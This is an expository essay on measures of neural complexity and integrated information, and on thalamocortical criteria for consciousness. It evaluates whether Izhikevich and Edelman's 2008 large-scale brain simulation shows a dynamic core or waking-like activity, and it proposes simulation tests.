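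Neural complexity dates from *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), which treats segregation as the relative independence of small subsets and integration as the departure of large subsets from independence. To calculate it for n units, one divides the system into a subset of k units and the rest, finds the mutual information between them and averages over all subsets of that size. One then adds up the averages for every size from one unit to half the system:

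C<sub>N</sub>(X) = Σ<sub>k=1…n/2</sub> ⟨MI(X<sub>k</sub>; X − X<sub>k</sub>)⟩

With real data, the probability of every joint state is impossible to estimate for more than a few units. Researchers often assume that the signals are Gaussian, in which case the covariance matrix, Σ, contains all the necessary information:

H(X) = ½ ln[(2πe)<sup>n</sup>|Σ|]

The vertical bars stand for the determinant, a single number calculated from the matrix. For units with a variance of 1, the determinant is 1 if they are uncorrelated and shrinks as their correlations grow.

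### Four units in two pairs

Suppose four Gaussian units, each with a variance of 1, form two pairs. The correlation is 0.8 within a pair and 0.2 between units in different pairs. The determinant is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for one pair and 0.1232 for all four units. The constants cancel, so for one pair

I = ½ ln(1/0.36) ≈ 0.511 nats

MI = ½ ln(0.36²/0.1232) ≈ 0.0253 nats

CI = 0.511/0.0253 ≈ 20

The units in a pair share about 20 times as much information with each other as the pair shares with the rest of the system, so each pair is a functional cluster. This ratio is not normalized and depends on the size of the subset, so comparing clusters of different sizes requires dividing it by its value for a uniform system.

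For neural complexity, a single unit shares 0.513 nats with the other three. There are six subsets of two units. Two of them are the pairs themselves, which share 0.025 nats with the rest, and the other four cut across both pairs and share 1.006 nats. The average is 0.679, so

C<sub>N</sub> = 0.513 + 0.679 ≈ 1.19 nats

This number would be zero for independent units, and it is useful only in comparison with another system. The table below compares the original system with three others, within each of which all the correlations are equal. A correlation of 0.4 is the average of the original system's six correlations, and 0.65 gives almost the same total integration as the original system.

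| System | Integration of all four | Cluster index of a pair | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs (0.8 and 0.2) | 1.05 | 20 | 1.19 |
| All correlations 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| All correlations 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| All correlations 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.45 |

When all the correlations are equal, the index of a pair falls below 1 because no pair stands out. Complexity is also lower than in the system with two pairs when the correlation is 0.4 or 0.65, but it is higher at 0.8, even though the four units then behave much more alike. Neural complexity rises with total correlation as well as with structure, so a high value does not by itself show that a system is differentiated. A fair comparison needs systems with about the same integration.

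The complexity of a whole system also gives little information about its clusters. The two-pair system has a complexity of 1.19 nats, but neither cluster contains more than two units. To test the hypothesis, one has to find a functional cluster and then calculate the complexity inside it.

### What the published results can support

Izhikevich and Edelman reported neither measure. They described "multiple anticorrelated functional clusters" in the simulated fMRI signal, but they identified these regions by the sign of their correlation with a seed region, which is a different test. Two Gaussian signals share 0.51 nats of mutual information whether their correlation is −0.8 or +0.8. Strong anticorrelation between two groups of regions would therefore count as interaction between them and lower the cluster index of each. By Tononi and Edelman's definition, the two groups might belong to one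 cluster.

The fMRI fluctuations are also too slow to establish a core by themselves. Fast exchanges could produce them, since areas that keep exciting each other are likely to become more and less active together, but a shared influence could produce them just as well.

The travelling waves have a more suitable time scale, because a wave crosses its own width in about a tenth of a second. However, even the widest waves cover well under 1 per cent of the cortical surface, and a dynamic core is supposed to be a cluster that joins distant regions. The core need not include the whole cortex, and long tracts could in principle link several waves into one cluster. If they did, waves in connected areas should start or change direction together more often than expected by chance, but nobody has checked this.

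Gamma rhythms in different places were out of phase, but this is weaker evidence against integration than it seems. If one area always lags another by a quarter of a cycle, their simultaneous activity has zero correlation, yet each rhythm can be predicted perfectly from the other. The paper does not show whether the lag stays constant, which is what matters for integration.

The best published evidence that the model integrates activity quickly over long distances is probably the alpha rhythm in its summed field potential, which shows that many parts of the model share some of their fluctuations within a tenth of a second. But a shared rhythm can be as repetitive as a seizure, so the alpha rhythm doesn't show whether the activity is differentiated.

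#### Causal reach and integration

A single extra spike eventually changed the firing of every neuron. This shows that a change in one place can reach every other place, but not that the network acts as a unit. If one cell sent signals to a thousand others that had no connections among themselves, a change in its firing would affect all of them, but they would not form an integrated group.

The 2008 result is stronger than this example because the choice of neuron made no significant difference. If a spike anywhere can affect the whole network, no part of the network is isolated. The spread also took about as long as a core may take to form under the hypothesis. But a functional cluster must interact more strongly within itself than with the rest of the network, and a disturbance that eventually reaches the whole network does not show whether such a cluster exists or where its boundary lies.

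#### Chaos and differentiation

A chaotic network keeps moving through new states, which seems to provide the variety that the hypothesis requires, but variety alone is poor evidence of a dynamic core. Four independent Gaussian units with a variance of 1 have a total entropy of 5.68 nats, compared with 4.63 for the two-pair system above, yet their neural complexity is zero. Sarasso and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, in which high entropy may come from one system of interacting elements or from a collection of independent ones.

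This objection has less force against the 2008 model than against a recording. The model ran without noise or input, so all the variety in its activity came from the neurons and their interactions. But this does not show how far those interactions reached. Each patch of cortex might be chaotic mainly because of its local circuit, with distant patches adding small disturbances that change exactly when its neurons spike but carry almost no usable information. Such a network would have many states, but the state of one area would have little systematic effect on another.

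The published results are therefore compatible with either a dynamic core or a patchwork of local activity. Izhikevich and Edelman had the data to distinguish the two, since they could record every spike.

### Why one measure is not enough

Izhikevich and Edelman knew the measures well. Two years before publishing the model, both had worked on *Theories and measures of consciousness* (Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2006), which compared neural complexity, information integration and causal density.

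Information integration, or Φ, is Tononi's later measure. Neural complexity uses the activity that a system happens to produce, whereas Φ depends on what its parts can do to each other. To calculate it, one divides the system in two, replaces the output of one half with random signals, measures how much the other half's responses vary, and repeats this in the opposite direction. Φ is the result for the system's weakest division. (The theory built around Φ also claims that the physical hardware matters, which is a separate issue from how a simulation scores.)

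Causal density uses Granger causality, a statistical method from economics. One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. For n units,

cd = α / [n(n − 1)]

where α is the number of significant links. Ten units have 90 possible links, so 27 significant ones give a density of 0.3. The measure needs fewer parameters than the other two, but it can mistake a shared influence for a causal link, and it becomes unreliable if the statistics of the signals drift.

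Seth and colleagues used an artificial network to show how misleading Φ can be. Each neuron j sends every neuron, including itself, a signal of +2<sup>j</sup> or −2<sup>j</sup>, depending on the sign of its own state. All the neurons receive the same total, so they always have the same state, and within two steps the network settles permanently into one of two states. But every combination of signs would produce a different total, so random signals from k neurons can put the others into 2<sup>k</sup> different states. A network of 100 neurons therefore has a Φ of 100 bits. Describing each neuron by its sign instead of its total leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but reduces Φ to at most 2 bits.

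Neural complexity and causal density also depend on the choice of variables, but this matters less for them because nobody has proposed that either measures the amount of experience. The paper concluded that no single measure captures all the relevant complexity and that researchers should combine several. It added that some aspects of consciousness probably can't be measured at all, so a satisfactory theory also needs qualitative elements.

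Later comparisons support the advice. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) tested six versions of Φ on simulated networks of eight Gaussian units and found that no two agreed consistently. Because these measures disagree even on eight units, a score from any one of them for a million neurons would deserve little trust.

#### A revised measure of integrated information

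Double counting explains one disagreement. A 2008 version of Φ takes the information that the whole system's past provides about its future and subtracts what each part's past provides about its own future. The result can be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, explain that this subtracts information twice if both parts hold it. Suppose two units are exact copies and each carries one bit from past to future. The pair also carries one bit, so the old measure gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The revised measure, Φ<sub>R</sub>, adds the shared bit back and gives zero, which is correct because the copies gain nothing from being together.

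The group calculated Φ<sub>R</sub> for pairs of brain regions from the fMRI signals of 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. Under anaesthesia, average Φ<sub>R</sub> fell for every combination of species and drug except mice given medetomidine with isoflurane. It rose again when the human volunteers recovered and when the researchers woke macaques by stimulating the central thalamus.

The fall is good evidence that Φ<sub>R</sub> follows something that anaesthetics disrupt, but that may be responsiveness rather than experience. Φ<sub>R</sub> fell in macaques under ketamine, but macaques cannot report whether they dreamed. People do report experiences when they wake from ketamine anaesthesia, so Sarasso and colleagues count it among the conscious states with high complexity.

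Φ<sub>R</sub> would be easy to calculate from the 2008 model's simulated fMRI signal and could be compared directly with the human values. Φ<sub>R</sub> alone could not identify a core, because fMRI is too slow and an average over pairs of regions does not show which regions belong together. The model may also lack part of the relevant biology. Luppi and colleagues found that integrated information broke down most where a gene typical of certain inhibitory neurons was most active, but the model has the same inhibitory circuit everywhere.

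### A pulse instead of a spike

Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index in 2013. It measures integration and differentiation together. A coil next to the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, and EEG records the response. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand but require different types of explanations* describes the index as a marker that distinguishes conscious wakefulness and dreaming (in REM sleep or under ketamine) from unconscious states.

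The researchers repeat the pulse many times, average the responses and estimate the activity at each place on the cortex. They then make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 if the activity differs significantly from the period before the pulse and 0 if it does not. A compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table, c. If the table has L entries and a share p of them are 1, then

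PCI = c log<sub>2</sub>L / [L H(p)]

where H(p) is the entropy per entry in bits. A response that stays in one place leaves most rows empty, and one that spreads everywhere in the same form makes the rows alike. Both tables compress well and score low. Only a response that is widespread and different from place to place scores high.

In 2016 Casarotto and colleagues, from the same research group, set the threshold at 0.31. This threshold separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error in 150 healthy people and patients who could report their experiences. The group then tested 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, and 36 scored above the threshold. Sarasso and colleagues report that international guidelines now recommend measures of this kind for diagnosing disorders of consciousness.

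To run the test on the 2008 model, one could make several hundred neighbouring neurons fire at once, 200 times, at two-second intervals. With plasticity off, the run would take about seven hours on the original cluster.

Each pulse would alter every later spike, as a single extra spike does, but chaos would not inflate the score much. The network would be in a different state at each pulse, so the chaotic part of the response would differ from trial to trial. Averaging over 200 trials would shrink it to about 7 per cent of its original size, leaving mainly the part that depends consistently on the pulse. This is an advantage over the single-spike test, which cannot separate the consistent and chaotic parts.

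The threshold of 0.31 should not be applied to the model, because it depends on human EEG, with its background noise and blurring by the skull. Comparing two states of the same network would be better. Izhikevich and Edelman suggested that simulating the effect of acetylcholine could induce sleep rhythms. If the index dropped in that state, as it does in sleeping people, the model would at least reproduce the change that makes the index useful.

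Even a high score would be limited evidence of consciousness, because nobody has shown that the index identifies consciousness in a system that may be incapable of it. The researchers validated the index on people, whose brains can clearly support consciousness, and used it to test whether they had that capacity at the time.

### A precedent in a smaller network

In *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network*, David Gamez (2010) applied a measure of this family to a simulated spiking network of about 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections. The network controlled the eye movements of a virtual robot and used models of emotion and imagination to avoid "negative" stimuli. Gamez wrote a formal definition of Tononi's theory, analysed the network and predicted how conscious states would be distributed in it. He had developed the approach in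 his doctoral thesis (Gamez, 2008), which presents it as a general method for predicting and describing the conscious states of artificial systems.

He rightly called the results predictions, because they are only as reliable as the theory behind them and there was no independent way to check them. His work shows that researchers can apply a theory of consciousness systematically to a spiking network. But the 2008 model has about 55 times as many neurons and 700 times as many connections as his network, so a similar analysis would have to treat groups of neurons as single units.

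### How to look for a core in the model

The settings below are suggestions for a first attempt, and the computing time assumes the original cluster.

| Choice | Suggestion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 90 patches of cortex and 10 groups of thalamic cells; separately, 16 larger regions | A unit of 10,000 neurons fires about 300 spikes in 10 milliseconds, enough for a roughly Gaussian count |
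| Time bins | 50 milliseconds for the main analysis, 2 milliseconds for gamma | A quarter of a gamma cycle lasts only about 5 milliseconds |
| Delays | Repeat the comparisons with one signal shifted by up to 200 milliseconds | Areas with a constant lag would otherwise seem independent |
| Length | 10 minutes to find clusters and another 10 to test them | 20 hours of computing |
| Surrogate data | 1,000 sets in which each unit's record is shifted by a different random time | Keeps each unit's own rhythm but destroys its relation to the others |
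| Control network | The same model with randomly reassigned long tracts | Shows whether a cluster depends on the human wiring |

Estimation errors would be large. If two groups of p and q Gaussian units are independent, their estimated mutual information averages about pq/2N nats instead of zero, where N is the number of independent samples. Ten minutes of activity in 50-millisecond bins gives 12,000 samples. The error for two groups of 50 units is then about 0.1 nats, but neural complexity adds up such errors over every subset size, so the estimated complexity of 100 independent units would average about 3.5 nats instead of zero. If neighbouring bins were so similar that only a tenth of the samples were effectively independent, the error would be at least 35 nats. The surrogates contain the same error, so one can estimate it from them and subtract it.

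The search for clusters introduces a different error. A hundred units have about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets, so a program can examine only a small fraction of them, and the best subset it finds will have a high index partly by chance. This is why each cluster is tested on a second recording. The same search should also be run on the surrogates.

Neural complexity needs a shortcut for the same reason. One could take a random sample of subsets of each size or use an approximation. *Neural complexity and structural connectivity* offers one for Gaussian systems that is quick to compute but accurate only if the units are weakly coupled. Another approximation considers only divisions between one unit and all the others:

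C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x<sub>i</sub> | X − x<sub>i</sub>)

where the last term is the entropy that remains in a unit when the states of all the others are known. In the earlier example, this gives 1.01 nats for the two pairs and 0.88 when all correlations are 0.8, which reverses the order that full neural complexity gives. The 16 larger regions are useful here because they have only 32,767 possible divisions, few enough to calculate neural complexity exactly and check the shortcut.

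The hardest problem is the short timescale. The core should form and change within fractions of a second, but half a second contains only ten 50-millisecond bins. If there are more units than samples, the estimated covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the formulas fail. Using the 16 regions and 2-millisecond bins gives 250 samples per half second, though neighbouring samples would be far from independent. Combining many half-second windows in which the network is in a similar state would help.

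The strongest evidence for a dynamic core would be a cluster that joins distant cortical areas with part of the thalamus within half a second, has a higher index than any surrogate, and is more complex inside than a uniform system with the same integration. Its membership should also change over time. Finding only small patches that move with the waves would mean the activity is local. A single cluster that included the whole network but had low complexity would be closer to a seizure than to a dynamic core.

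## Does the model meet thalamocortical criteria?

Researchers who judge consciousness by how the cortex and thalamus work may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that mammals need a working thalamocortical system to be conscious. Izhikevich and Edelman relied on this claim when they chose what to simulate, and *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) supports it with studies of human patients and other primates. Tononi (2005) adds that having many neurons is not enough, since the cerebellum has a comparable number but its activity matters far less to experience.

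A stronger claim is that a particular kind of activity in this system marks the conscious state. Tononi and Koch (2008) hold that consciousness seems to require only that the system works much as it does in wakefulness. They cite dreams in REM sleep, when people have vivid experiences while cut off from their surroundings and their recorded brain activity is close to that of waking. On this view, the 2008 model's lack of senses would not matter if its activity resembled that of waking or dreaming.

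None of these works argues for the strongest claim, that the same activity would produce consciousness in any medium, including a computer. Gerald Edelman came closest, because he wanted to build a conscious artifact, but he thought it would also need a body and a memory of what mattered to it. People who reject this claim will not accept any pattern of activity as proof that a simulation is conscious. Even if they accepted it, they would still need evidence that the model's activity is of the right kind.

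### Fast activity across the brain

The best-known criteria come from Seth, Baars and David (not Gerald) Edelman, in *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals* (2005). Scientists normally judge that people are conscious from their accurate reports, which other species can't give, so the three authors looked for evidence in the brain. They concluded that human consciousness involves widespread, relatively fast, low-amplitude interactions in the thalamocortical system, driven by current tasks and conditions, and that other mammals have the same features. *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* gives the relevant EEG range as 20 to 70 cycles per second, typical of waking and REM sleep.

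The amplitude is low because the neurons' activity is not synchronized. In deep sleep, by contrast, large numbers of neurons become active and fall silent together, which produces big, slow waves.

The 2008 model does poorly on this criterion because delta and alpha, both slower than 20 cycles per second, dominate its summed field potential. The prominent delta is a bigger problem than the faint gamma, since gamma is also faint in human EEG. The model's activity is widespread, but no task or stimulus drives it.

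The delta counts against the model, but not conclusively. Frohlich (2021), in *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, notes that high-amplitude delta is very common in deep sleep, anaesthesia, generalized seizures, coma and the vegetative state, probably because much of the cortex has become inactive. The paper's subject, however, is the exceptions to this link between delta and unconsciousness. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* also warns that spontaneous EEG often misleads doctors about individual patients with disorders of consciousness, and describes the response to a pulse as more reliable.

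*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* compared the effects of stimulating the acetylcholine system in prefrontal and parietal cortex. The level of consciousness did not always change along with EEG measures of connectivity, slow oscillations and complexity. If simulating acetylcholine removed delta from the model, its EEG would therefore look more awake, but this would not establish that anything else about its state had changed.

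Alpha is also ambiguous, because it is strong in people who are awake with their eyes closed but can also occur under the anaesthetic propofol, when it shifts towards the front of the brain. A map of alpha strength across the model's cortex would show which pattern the model's alpha resembles more. Izhikevich and Edelman report alpha in the whole network and in regions of it, but they don't say which regions had the most.

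### Whether the model was asleep

In their application for supercomputer time, listed on Grantome, the researchers seem to answer the question directly. They wrote that they "currently have modeled ongoing activity only during sleep" and would need to explore many parameter settings to find other states. Whether this applies to the published results depends on when they wrote the application.

The database dates are misleading. According to a record from NIH (2008) for another project under the same parent grant, the grant's eighteenth year ran from August 2008 to July 2009. NIH lists the Institute's text, with the remark about sleep unchanged, under the nineteenth year, which presumably began more than a year after the paper came out.

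The text itself must be older. It cites nothing later than 2007, not even the 2008 paper. It cites an article from the 24th issue of that year's *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a weekly journal, so the researchers probably finished writing after early June 2007. It gives only an electronic identifier for Izhikevich's paper on dopamine, whereas the 2008 paper, which the journal received in December 2007, gives the volume and page numbers. The application also reports a program four times slower than the published one. This evidence suggests that the text was written in the second half of 2007, before the published simulations were complete.

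The remark is therefore good evidence about an earlier version of the model but weaker evidence about the final one. In the paper, Izhikevich and Edelman propose inducing sleep oscillations as future work, which would be odd if they thought the network was already asleep. In the abstract for his 2009 lecture, *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich says he will discuss how sleep oscillations affect plasticity and memory, but he gives no results. The team may have found settings that made the activity more wakeful late in 2007, or they may have just stopped calling the same slow activity sleep.

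#### What spikes can and cannot settle

The model's average firing rate doesn't show whether its activity is closer to wakefulness or deep sleep because, as Tononi points out, neurons fire at similar average rates in both. The apparently random firing of the model's pyramidal cells is also weak evidence. A cell could alternate between half a second of random firing at 5 spikes per second and half a second of silence, much as cells do in deep sleep, and still average 2.5 spikes per second, like the model's cells. The coefficient of variation of its intervals would be about 1.1, compared with 1 for a Poisson process, so the two would be hard to tell apart on a plot.

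The difference is clearer in the population, because in deep sleep many cells fall silent together. Izhikevich and Edelman saw several waves appear and disappear in different places, which suggests that the whole cortex did not switch on and off at once. But individual regions could still have done so. One could check this by plotting how often a neuron is at each voltage. Alternation between active and silent periods usually produces two peaks, and continuous waking activity produces one.

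Comparing two states of the same network would be better still. Hill and Tononi (2005), in *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system*, built a model of parts of two visual areas with their thalamic and reticular nuclei. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* gives its size as more than 65,000 neurons. In the model's waking mode, the cells fired irregularly and responded selectively to visual stimuli. In its sleep mode, they showed slow oscillations that closely resembled those recorded in living animals and in tissue. Increasing the potassium leak from the cells was enough to switch the network from waking to sleep.

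Izhikevich's equations have no separate potassium leak, but a modeller can add one as an extra current, −g(v + 90). Here g is the added conductance in nanosiemens, and −90 millivolts is a typical voltage at which potassium stops flowing. For the textbook pyramidal cell, with x again the distance above the resting voltage of −60, the condition for a steady state becomes

0.7x² − (12 + g)x + I − 30g = 0

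and the current at which the cell can no longer rest is

I = (12 + g)²/2.8 + 30g

Without the added leak, this current is the 51.4 picoamperes calculated earlier. Adding 1 nanosiemens of leak raises it to about 90 picoamperes. If a larger leak turned the 2008 model's usual activity into synchronized slow waves, the original state would have been at least more wakeful than the new one. If almost nothing changed except the firing rate, the network was probably already close to sleep.

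### Loops through specific and nonspecific nuclei

Rodolfo Llinás proposed that consciousness depends on gamma activity in two sets of loops between the thalamus and cortex. The specific thalamic nuclei supply the content of an experience, such as a touch on the hand, and the nonspecific nuclei supply the context, including the brain's internal state. Both send input to the same pyramidal cells, which respond strongly when the two inputs arrive together.

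Llinás, Leznik and Urbano (2002), in *Temporal binding via cortical coincidence detection of specific and nonspecific thalamocortical inputs*, looked for such an effect in slices of mouse brain, using a dye that reveals changes in voltage. Stimulating the centrolateral nucleus, which is nonspecific, activated the reticular nucleus and cortical layers 1, 5 and 6. Inputs from a specific nucleus mainly reach the middle layers. When the researchers stimulated both nuclei together, the response in layer 5 was larger than the sum of its responses to each nucleus alone, including at about 40 pulses per second. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but experiments on slices can't show whether the mechanism is related to experience.

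The 2008 model contains specific and nonspecific thalamic nuclei and a reticular nucleus. *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker* confirms that it has separate parameters for specific and nonspecific cells, although the SpiNNaker model used only the specific-cell parameters. However, Izhikevich and Edelman based the axons of both cell types on the lateral geniculate nucleus, which is a specific nucleus. If the two inputs end mostly in the same layers, the model's pyramidal cells cannot combine them along the dendrite as the mouse cells did.

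It is also unknown whether the thalamus took part in the model's gamma rhythm. Basket cells produced the rhythm locally, and the 2006 network of 1,000 neurons produced gamma without a thalamus. The theory could be tested by measuring whether gamma in the specific and nonspecific thalamic nuclei keeps a constant relationship with gamma in the cortex, then silencing the nonspecific cells to see whether the relationship between cortical areas weakens.

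Having a reticular nucleus does not prove that the model is in a waking state either. Jones (2002), in *Thalamic circuitry and thalamocortical synchrony*, explains that the cortex can excite thalamic relay cells directly, which synchronizes fast activity, or inhibit them through the reticular nucleus, which synchronizes slow activity. The same anatomy therefore supports both fast and slow activity. Blocking cortical input to the reticular nucleus would be a simple test of whether the inhibitory route causes the model's delta rhythm.

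*Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, rejects gamma synchrony as a marker of consciousness because it can persist during anaesthesia and dreamless sleep. This is a strong argument against treating gamma as sufficient. Conscious perception may still need the coupling Llinás described, but finding gamma in a simulation is little evidence that the simulation is conscious.

### A dynamic core in the thalamus

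Tononi and Edelman expected the dynamic core to include much of the cortex. Ward (2011), in *The thalamic dynamic core theory of conscious experience*, instead places the core in the thalamus. He proposes that primary consciousness arises from synchronized activity in the dendrites of thalamic neurons, which inhibition from the reticular nucleus helps coordinate. According to Closer to Truth's *Ward's Thalamic Dynamic Core and Min's Thalamic Reticular Gate*, he mainly means higher-order nuclei, especially those that serve the frontal cortex. He summarizes the theory as "Cortex computes, thalamus experiences" in lecture slides, *The Role of the Thalamus in Human Consciousness*.

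Ward argues that people experience the results of mental processes but not the processes themselves. In one memory experiment, people search a short list of digits at about 25 to 35 milliseconds per item without noticing the search. Ward infers that most cortical processing is unconscious and that experience must occur outside the cortex. The inference is weak, since some cortical activity could be conscious even if most of it is not.

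His evidence from brain injury is more impressive. One study found thalamic damage in every patient it examined who was in a vegetative state after a non-traumatic injury, such as a lack of oxygen. Another found that patients in a vegetative state had lost about 30 per cent of the neurons in the thalamus's dorsomedial nucleus, compared with less than 5 per cent in people with moderate disability. An autopsy of Karen Ann Quinlan, who had been in a vegetative state for years, found massive losses in the thalamus but little in the cortex. General anaesthetics also depress thalamic activity.

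But all this would also be true if the thalamus merely kept the cortex able to support experience. Ward notes that after traumatic injuries the damage was in the thalamus, the white matter beneath the cortex or both, which suggests that consciousness depends on whether the thalamus and cortex can communicate. *Illuminating consciousness* concludes that no single brain region is both necessary and sufficient for waking consciousness.

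Those who locate consciousness in the cortex alone can cite smaller cortical injuries that remove just one aspect of conscious vision, such as motion, colour or shape. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* lists the areas involved. Such specific losses would be hard to explain unless the cortex contributed to the content of experience. Ward can reply that these injuries deprive the thalamus of cortical results it would otherwise have displayed. He also cites children born with almost no cortex but an intact thalamus who react to family members, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they have some form of awareness.

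The dispute determines which recordings of the 2008 model matter. On a cortical view, the published spikes and field potentials are the relevant data, and the thalamus matters only through its effects on them. Almost nothing relevant to Ward's view has been published, because the main text reports no separate measurements of thalamic activity. But the simulation computes the dendritic voltages of thalamic cells, so one could record these voltages and test whether they synchronize within about 200 milliseconds, the time scale Ward gives for a dynamic core. One could then remove the reticular inhibition to see whether the synchrony depends on it, as he predicts.

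### Dendrites under thalamic control

In 2020, Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum made a more specific proposal about large pyramidal cells in layer 5. These cells receive sensory signals near the cell body and signals from other parts of the cortex on their uppermost dendrites. On this theory, conscious processing requires the cell to combine the two, which it can do only when the diffusely projecting matrix neurons of the thalamus allow the upper dendrites and cell body to communicate. *Dendritic integration theory* presents this as an explanation of both the state of consciousness and its contents.

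Research on anaesthesia directly supports the proposal. *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes* (Müller, Munn and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that several classes of anaesthetic block communication between the two parts of these cells.

The 2008 model has part of the mechanism the theory requires, since dendritic spikes in its layer 5 cells can cause bursts. But the theory also requires the thalamus to control this process, and Izhikevich and Edelman report only a general influence of background activity on it.

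Two simulation runs should show whether such control emerged without being programmed. In the first, one would silence the nonspecific thalamic cells and count how often a dendritic spike still leads to a burst. In the second, one would instead remove an equal amount of excitation from cortical neurons. If both changes reduced bursts by the same amount, the thalamus would be only another source of excitation.

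### What a positive test looks like

#### Bursts and detection in mice

Two later models show how to go beyond checking whether a model has the right parts. Whyte and colleagues, including Aru and Larkum, built thalamic control of layer 5 cells into their ring model. They tested it against experiments in which Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report when a whisker moved.

In the mice, bursts in layer 5 cells distinguished trials in which the animal reported a whisker movement, correctly or not, from trials in which it did not. Exciting the upper dendrites with light made the mice report more movements, including some that had not happened. Inhibiting either the dendrites or a thalamic nucleus rich in matrix neurons meant the whisker had to move further before the mice reported it.

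Whyte and colleagues simulated a movement as a pulse of current to part of the ring, against random background input. They counted a detection if the layer 5 cells fired more than a set number of spikes in the following second. When they applied disturbances matching those used in the mice, the detection curve shifted in the same directions as theirs. Inhibiting the dendrites and inhibiting the thalamus both reduced bursts and raised the detection threshold, so the two look alike in behaviour, but they worked differently in the model. Inhibiting the dendrites kept them further from the point where they produce a long-lasting calcium signal, whereas inhibiting the thalamus mostly reduced communication between dendrite and cell body.

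The researchers then used the same network and parameters to simulate binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them. Two groups of cells competed, and the group that first formed a self-sustaining loop with the thalamus became dominant. Reusing the parameters makes it less likely that they had tuned the model to one task.

In the whisker task, "awareness" means that an ideal observer could tell from the spike count whether a stimulus had occurred. A simple sensor could meet that standard, so meeting it does not amount to having an experience. The researchers claim only that bursting loops may be a necessary part of the mechanism of perceptual awareness.

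#### Anaesthesia and recovery in a whole-brain model

Müller and colleagues tested the state of a whole brain rather than perception of one stimulus. They simulated 400 patches of cortex with their thalamic connections. Each patch is a neural mass, a set of equations for the average firing rates of populations of neurons, so the model does not simulate individual spikes. Its waking settings came from recordings of people with their eyes closed, and the correlations between its regions matched those in human fMRI data with a coefficient of 0.44.

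The researchers imitated propofol by making inhibition last longer. They then stimulated matrix neurons in the thalamus, either at the site with the highest proportion of these neurons or at the site with the lowest. The table's last column is calculated on the assumption that the published recoveries are percentages of the anaesthetized values.

| Measure | Change under simulated propofol | Change after high-matrix stimulation | Final value, compared with waking |
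|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to disturbance | −18% | +30% | 107% |
| Variability of synchrony | −24% | +32% | 100% |
| How long activity resembles its recent past | −34% | +20% | 79% |
| Share of variation in the largest shared pattern | −19% | +32% | 107% |

Average cortical firing recovered to 2.98 spikes per second after high-matrix stimulation, close to the waking rate of 3.25, but reached only 2.40 after low-matrix stimulation. The simulation also agreed with experiments on macaques. Propofol reduced the coherence of alpha activity between a frontal and a parietal area that help control eye movements, and stimulating the central thalamus restored the coherence and roused the animals. The high-matrix site corresponded to the nucleus where stimulation worked best, and the low-matrix site to one where it was much less effective.

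The agreement on the stimulation site is the most persuasive result, because it links a specific part of the thalamus to recovery in both the model and the animals. Still, the high-matrix site also restored more firing, so part of its advantage may be that more excitation reached the cortex. Very strong stimulation pushed the model into a seizure-like state. A fair test must therefore match total firing between sites.

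#### The same test on the 2008 model

A modeller could test the 2008 model in a similar way. They would turn on the minis, so that stronger inhibition did not silence the network, and then lengthen the fast GABA currents until alpha coherence between frontal and parietal areas fell. Stimulating the nonspecific thalamic cells should then restore coherence, and should do so more than stimulating the specific cells strongly enough to raise cortical firing by the same amount.

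The shared geniculate template could easily cause this test to fail, so it would be worth also testing a version of the network in which the nonspecific cells have diffuse axons that reach layer 1. Running four conditions in each version, for five simulated minutes per condition, would take 40 hours on the original cluster, and preparing the rewired network would take another 60. If only the rewired version recovered, the wiring of the nonspecific nuclei would be at fault, and a modeller could correct it without changing the rest of the design.
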